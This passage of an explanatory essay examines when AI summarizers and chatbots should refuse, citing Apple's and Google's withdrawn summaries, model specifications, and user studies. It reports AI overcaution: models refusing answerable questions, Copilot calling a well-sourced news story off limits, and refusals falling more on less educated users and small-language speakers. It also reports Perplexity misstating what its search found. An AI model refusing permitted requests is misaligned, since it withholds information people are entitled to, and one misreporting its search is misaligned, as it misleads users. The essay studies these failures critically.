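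The sources weren't thin either, since hospitals and laboratories publish plenty about liver tests. The problem was that the question left out details about the patient, and the summary gave general figures without mentioning that those details were missing. A check that compares each figure with a source could have passed every one. Two months later, Xu and colleagues found that health had the highest rate of supported claims, at 94.8%, but that rate doesn't measure whether a summary leaves out a necessary warning. Instead of showing nothing, Google could have explained that the normal range depends on the patient and the laboratory, and advised readers to use the range printed on their own results.

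### Apple's suspension

Apple had withdrawn summaries on a much larger scale a year earlier. In late 2024 it introduced a feature that condensed several phone notifications into a line or two. That December, a summary of BBC alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself, and the BBC complained. In January 2025, another summary said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he played the final. Later that month, Apple suspended the feature for all news and entertainment apps.

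These summaries had very little source material, because a news alert is often a single headline. The system had to combine several unrelated headlines without the articles that would have explained them. Apple used the simplest kind of topic rule, withholding summaries by type of app instead of trying to identify alerts that were too short to combine. This removed accurate summaries along with false ones. Unlike Google's rules, though, Apple's was public, so users and publishers could tell why the summaries had gone.

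Apple brought back news summaries in iOS 26, the iPhone software it released in September 2025. Users could choose whether to turn them on, and Apple warned that summarizing might change the meaning of a headline. The choice and the warning helped users to be careful, but did not make it easier to summarize a few short headlines accurately.

### Written rules for chatbots

A chatbot usually has to reply with something, so its developer's rules concern what it should write when evidence is lacking. OpenAI sets out the intended behaviour of its models in a document called the Model Spec. The 2025 editions rank five outcomes from best to worst:

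1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

They also advise a model to express uncertainty when the uncertainty would or should affect what the user does, especially if a mistake could have serious consequences.

Unlike the usual benchmark scoring, the ranking places giving no answer above giving a wrong one. But it only orders the outcomes and doesn't specify the penalty for errors, which a model would need to set a threshold. The ranking also doesn't account for sources, so a lucky guess counts as right even if no fetched page supports it.

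In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to match its confidence to the evidence and to acknowledge when it doesn't know something. Anthropic also tells Claude to be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites, which applies more directly to a planted page. Neither company's document sets a minimum number of sources or explains how to tell whether two of them are independent. Anthropic's instructions should lead Claude to distrust the ferry company's website if Claude recognises who owns it, but they wouldn't help it spot the nine reprints.

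## What does refusing cost, and what can a system offer instead?

A system can keep its error rate low by refusing most questions, but it then withholds many correct answers it could have given. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case from a test called HalluLens. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate when it did answer, but it refused 57% of the questions that had an answer.

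### Lost answers

Irrelevant search results can make a model refuse questions it would otherwise get right. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, on factual questions in Chinese. Of the questions the model could usually answer from memory, it refused none when given no documents and 35.5% when given ten irrelevant ones.

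The researchers also trained versions of the model to reply "I don't know" to questions outside its knowledge. One learned from questions alone, and another from questions paired with irrelevant documents. The first two columns of figures in the table are for ten irrelevant documents, and the second is calculated from the published rates.

| Version of the model | Refused questions it knew | Refused questions it didn't know | Refused when one of ten documents had the answer |
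|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.5% | 37% | 0% |
| Trained on questions alone | 67.8% | 76% | 7.0% |
| Trained with irrelevant documents | 27.0% | 58% | 23.0% |

The original model's refusals were almost unrelated to whether it could answer correctly. Training on questions alone mostly made it refuse more questions of every kind. Training with irrelevant documents made its refusals more selective, but the model then refused nearly a quarter of the questions even when a document contained the answer.

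Zhou and colleagues count it as over-refusal when a model declines a question it could have answered from memory. That makes sense for a general chatbot, but a news summarizer given ten irrelevant pages may be right to decline. Although models often answer correctly from insufficient context, the reader would have no source to check. The last column shows a clearer loss, since a source supported the answer and the user still didn't get it.

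### Where people go after a refusal

A common argument against refusing is that people will look for the answer somewhere worse. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Nahar and colleagues measured how people rate refusals, but left the question of what people do after a refusal to future research.

The outcome of a refusal probably depends on the subject. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, ordinary search results did better than the AI summaries above them, so a user who scrolled past the summaries might have been better off. In a data void, the search results lead to the same weak page the summarizer declined to use, and the user reads it without any warning. Someone who asks another chatbot may get a confident answer based on that page.

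### Who gets refused most

A rule that sounds neutral can affect some people much more than others. Suppose a summarizer requires two independent sources, and of every 1,000 requests it receives, 900 concern large cities and 100 concern small towns. If it refuses 2% of the city requests and 50% of the small-town ones, its overall refusal rate is only 6.8%. But requests about small towns account for almost three-quarters of the refusals, though they make up only a tenth of all requests.

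A system that refuses when sources are thin would also refuse people with rare diseases and speakers of small languages, whose sources may always be thin. Refusals about a new event are usually temporary, but people may need the information most in the first hours. If the system never refused, people with rare diseases and speakers of small languages would also receive many of the wrong answers, so requiring less evidence before answering them would replace one disadvantage with another. The system should instead search harder for sources on their behalf, or tell them what the one available source contains.

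The available measurements cover languages rather than local news or rare diseases, and the results are mixed. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical questions, found that GPT-4o refused 0.44% of 3,600 open-ended questions in nine languages. If each language had the same number of questions, that is 16 refusals, 14 of them in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-4o refused none in English or German. GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The gap between languages was large in relative terms but affected few answers, and it may reflect the companies' safety policies rather than a lack of evidence.

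Instructions to be careful can also work differently across languages. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems. When the prompt told them to watch for unsolvable problems, the multilingual models caught these about equally well in English, French and Greek, but wrongly declined more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. With the ordinary prompt, two Qwen3 models made fewer such mistakes in Greek than in English. A designer who tunes a refusal prompt in English therefore can't assume it will work the same way in other languages.

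Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, estimated hallucination rates for six families of open models in 30 languages. After adjusting for answer length, they found no apparent correlation between a language's hallucination rate and how much material exists in it online, which makes it harder to justify more refusals in small languages. Smaller models hallucinated more, as did models that supported more languages. The study used Wikipedia articles as references, so it doesn't show what happens when a Zulu speaker asks about a local event that no website has covered.

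Refusals may also depend on who the user appears to be. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that Claude withheld information more often from less educated users. The models it tested are now old, but an audit of refusals could easily make the same comparison.

### Refusal as an editorial failure

The BBC and the EBU published the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) alongside their study of AI assistants. The toolkit lists refusing to answer legitimate news questions as a failure, in the same category as an over-confident tone.

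In the main example of a refusal, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a doctor in a small town was accused of abusing patients. Copilot replied that the topic was off limits, even though there was no shortage of sources. NRK had covered the case intensively and considered it one of the biggest Norwegian stories of the past year. In an example of over-confidence, ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE in its own voice that Marine Le Pen's situation was a turning point in French politics.

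The *Toolkit* attributes such refusals mainly to guardrails, which withhold answers because of their topic, so its criticism doesn't apply to a system that declines because it has found too little. The guide also calls for an assistant to convey how certain a statement is. When sources are thin, this will sometimes mean admitting that it can't answer.

### Six replies to one question

A summarizer has several options between a full answer and a flat refusal. Suppose that on 10 May a user asks when the Tarn Bridge will reopen, and the search finds one article in a local newspaper, the Tarn Gazette. The article cites council engineers for the cause of the closure but gives no source for the reopening date, 2 June.

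| Type of reply | What the user sees | What a reader could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't answer that question." | Nobody has published a date, or the topic is off limits. |
| Links only | A link with the headline "Tarn Bridge to reopen on 2 June". | The date is official, because it is the top result. |
| Supported claims only | "The Tarn Bridge has been closed since January, when council engineers found a crack." | Nobody has given a reopening date. |
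| Attributed statement | "The Tarn Gazette reports that the bridge will reopen on 2 June." | The newspaper got the date from the council. |
| Hedged answer | "The bridge will probably reopen around 2 June." | The date comes from a good source, but the repairs might overrun. |
| Question to the user | "Will you be crossing by car or on foot?" | The system knows the date and needs only this detail. |

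The hedged answer is misleading because "probably" can express two kinds of doubt. It can mean that the builders are unsure when they will finish, or that the newspaper's date may be wrong. A driver who assumes the builders are unsure might allow a few extra days, which may not be enough if the newspaper's date is wrong.

Claim filtering shows only the better-supported claims, so the reply is accurate but doesn't mention that somebody has published a date. A reader who later sees 2 June elsewhere may mistake the report that the summarizer left out for new confirmation.

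For this request, the attributed statement is the best starting point because it keeps the useful information and identifies who is responsible for it. A second sentence can prevent the wrong inference: "The article doesn't explain where the date came from, and the council's website has no reopening notice." Attribution works less well when the reader has never heard of the source. If the date came from the ferry company's website, the reply would also have to mention who owns it.

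### How people react to refusals

In a February 2026 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, 599 Americans each rated 18 replies to general questions. Some participants saw nine true answers and nine false ones. For others, two or four of the replies were refusals, either unexplained or with a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information.

People preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They rated their satisfaction with an unexplained refusal at about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving a reason raised the rating to 1.91 when only two replies were refusals. With four refusals, it rose to 1.41, but that increase was not statistically significant.

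A developer who used these satisfaction ratings to train a model would teach it to guess.

Refusing also didn't lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused. But overall ratings of the system hardly differed between the groups, so companies may lose less goodwill by refusing than the ratings of single replies suggest. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so giving them more guesses would be a poor way to please them.

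The participants hadn't chosen the questions and faced no consequences for believing a false answer. Someone who has missed a train because of a wrong answer might rate a refusal more favorably. The refusals also contained no links or partial information, so the experiment tested a weak version of what a system could offer.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

Designers often assume that when a system abstains, people decide as they would without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. An AI model scored each cause. For one group, the researchers replaced the scores that were likely to mislead, about 89% of which were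 wrong, with a message that the model "defers to you".

| For the misleading scores | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. They seem to have read a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box beforehand to confirm that it wasn't one. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had.

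A summary that omits a claim without notice could mislead in the same way. If a summary of a drug's side effects covers nausea and headaches but leaves out liver damage because the evidence was thin, a reader may conclude that the drug is safe for the liver. These results suggest that even a notice of the omission might not fully prevent this mistake.

Showing a wrong answer also does harm, because it can discourage people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment the advice appeared automatically, much as a summary does above search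 results. People declined 35% of the questions without the advice and 1% with it.

In another experiment, some participants could choose whether to ask the AI. They answered 10% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 75.9. Participants without access answered 28% correctly, with an average confidence of 29.6. Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones improved accuracy but didn't bring back most of the lost caution.

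This is strong evidence that a wrong summary can stop people from recognising the limits of their own knowledge. It doesn't show that a refusal would preserve their caution, because the experiments compared wrong advice with no AI. The clinicians' results are a reason to doubt that a refusal has the same effect as having no AI.

### Expressions of doubt and questions to the user

A hedge is useful if it makes people reject wrong answers and keep right ones, but often it just makes them accept fewer answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of AI answers without making their decisions more accurate.

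More precise uncertainty signals don't necessarily solve this. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less confident in their own answers, but they also searched the web less and checked fewer links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The questions were hard enough that outside checking may not have helped much either, and the uncertainty scores came from a small, older model that could show high confidence when it was wrong. A designer should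 still test whether a display improves decisions before assuming more detail is better.

Asking the user a question can have a similar side effect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two-thirds of the recommendations then broke one of the stated requirements.

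People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, while the other group accepted 39%. Acceptance of the sound ones rose by a similar amount, from 61% to 76%, so the questions didn't make people better at telling sound recommendations from flawed ones. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations followed the preferences people had given. But people were more likely to accept a flaw in a part of the plan that a question had touched on (60%) than in the other part (43%).

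A summarizer should ask the user a question when the request is unclear, for example if there are two Tarn Bridges. Asking can't supply a fact that the sources lack. If the summarizer asks about the user's travel plans and then gives the newspaper's unsupported date, the question may only make that date more convincing.

### What a useful refusal contains

A good refusal should let the reader continue from where the system stopped. For that, it needs to cover what the system searched, what it found, what is missing and what would settle the question. For the Tarn Bridge, it could read:

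"I can't confirm a reopening date. I searched the council's website and local news on 10 May. The Tarn Gazette gives 2 June but doesn't give a source, and I found no reopening notice from the council. The council's roads office should be able to confirm the date."

A refusal this detailed differs little from a partial answer. The system does not present the date as fact, but it tells the reader everything it found.

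*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a working system that answers questions about American tax documents. If even the closest passage isn't similar enough to the question, the system abstains and reports in plain language that the evidence is insufficient. If it has found something relevant, it can also show the closest passages and explain why they don't fully answer the question. A tax analyst can then decide whether to investigate further and has a record of why the system stopped.

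This message covers what the system found and what is missing. It doesn't need a long account of the search because the system uses a fixed collection of 298 documents. A web summarizer would need to give one. The message could be more useful if it also named the form or tax office most likely to have the answer. In a test with 55 questions, the system's abstention accuracy was 88%. With so few questions, that figure is rough, and it measures whether the system abstained on the right questions, not whether the message helped anyone. The similarity rule has the same weakness as any relevance cut-off.

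The message has to describe the search accurately, which systems can fail to do. The *Toolkit* reports that Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published relevant articles. A program should therefore fill in this part of the message from the search records, instead of having a language model write it from memory.

The wording matters as well. In another example from the *Toolkit*, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian news website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the website, he had not. "I found no report of this" would have been accurate.

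### Are caveats worth the reader's time?

All these alternatives face the objection that people ignore routine caveats. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the major AI products already warn users to check for mistakes, yet people often accept wrong answers without checking. This is unsurprising, because the same warning appears below every answer and so doesn't help users judge any particular one. The refusal experiment suggests that even a relevant explanation loses much of its effect when people see it often. If a summarizer added three sentences of explanation to every reply, its users would soon learn to skip them.

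A caveat should therefore appear only when something is wrong with the evidence for that claim, and it should identify the problem. Readers can act on "the newspaper doesn't name a source for the date" but not on "AI can make mistakes." It is reasonable to expect specific caveats to work better, but the experiments with uncertainty displays suggest they might not, although none tested this kind of sentence.

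The other part of the objection is that caveats shift work from the system to the reader. If 100,000 readers each spend a minute checking the council's website, they spend almost 1,700 hours in total on a check the system could have made once. A company shouldn't use a caveat to avoid that check. A caveat is fair when the reader can do something the system can't, such as phone the roads office or judge how much a wrong date would matter.

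Some readers, such as a patient with a rare disease, may have no way to judge four case reports. Warning them that the evidence is weak still leaves them with the hardest part of the decision, which is how much to trust the reports. The system can help by naming someone who could judge the evidence, such as a specialist clinic or a patients' organisation.
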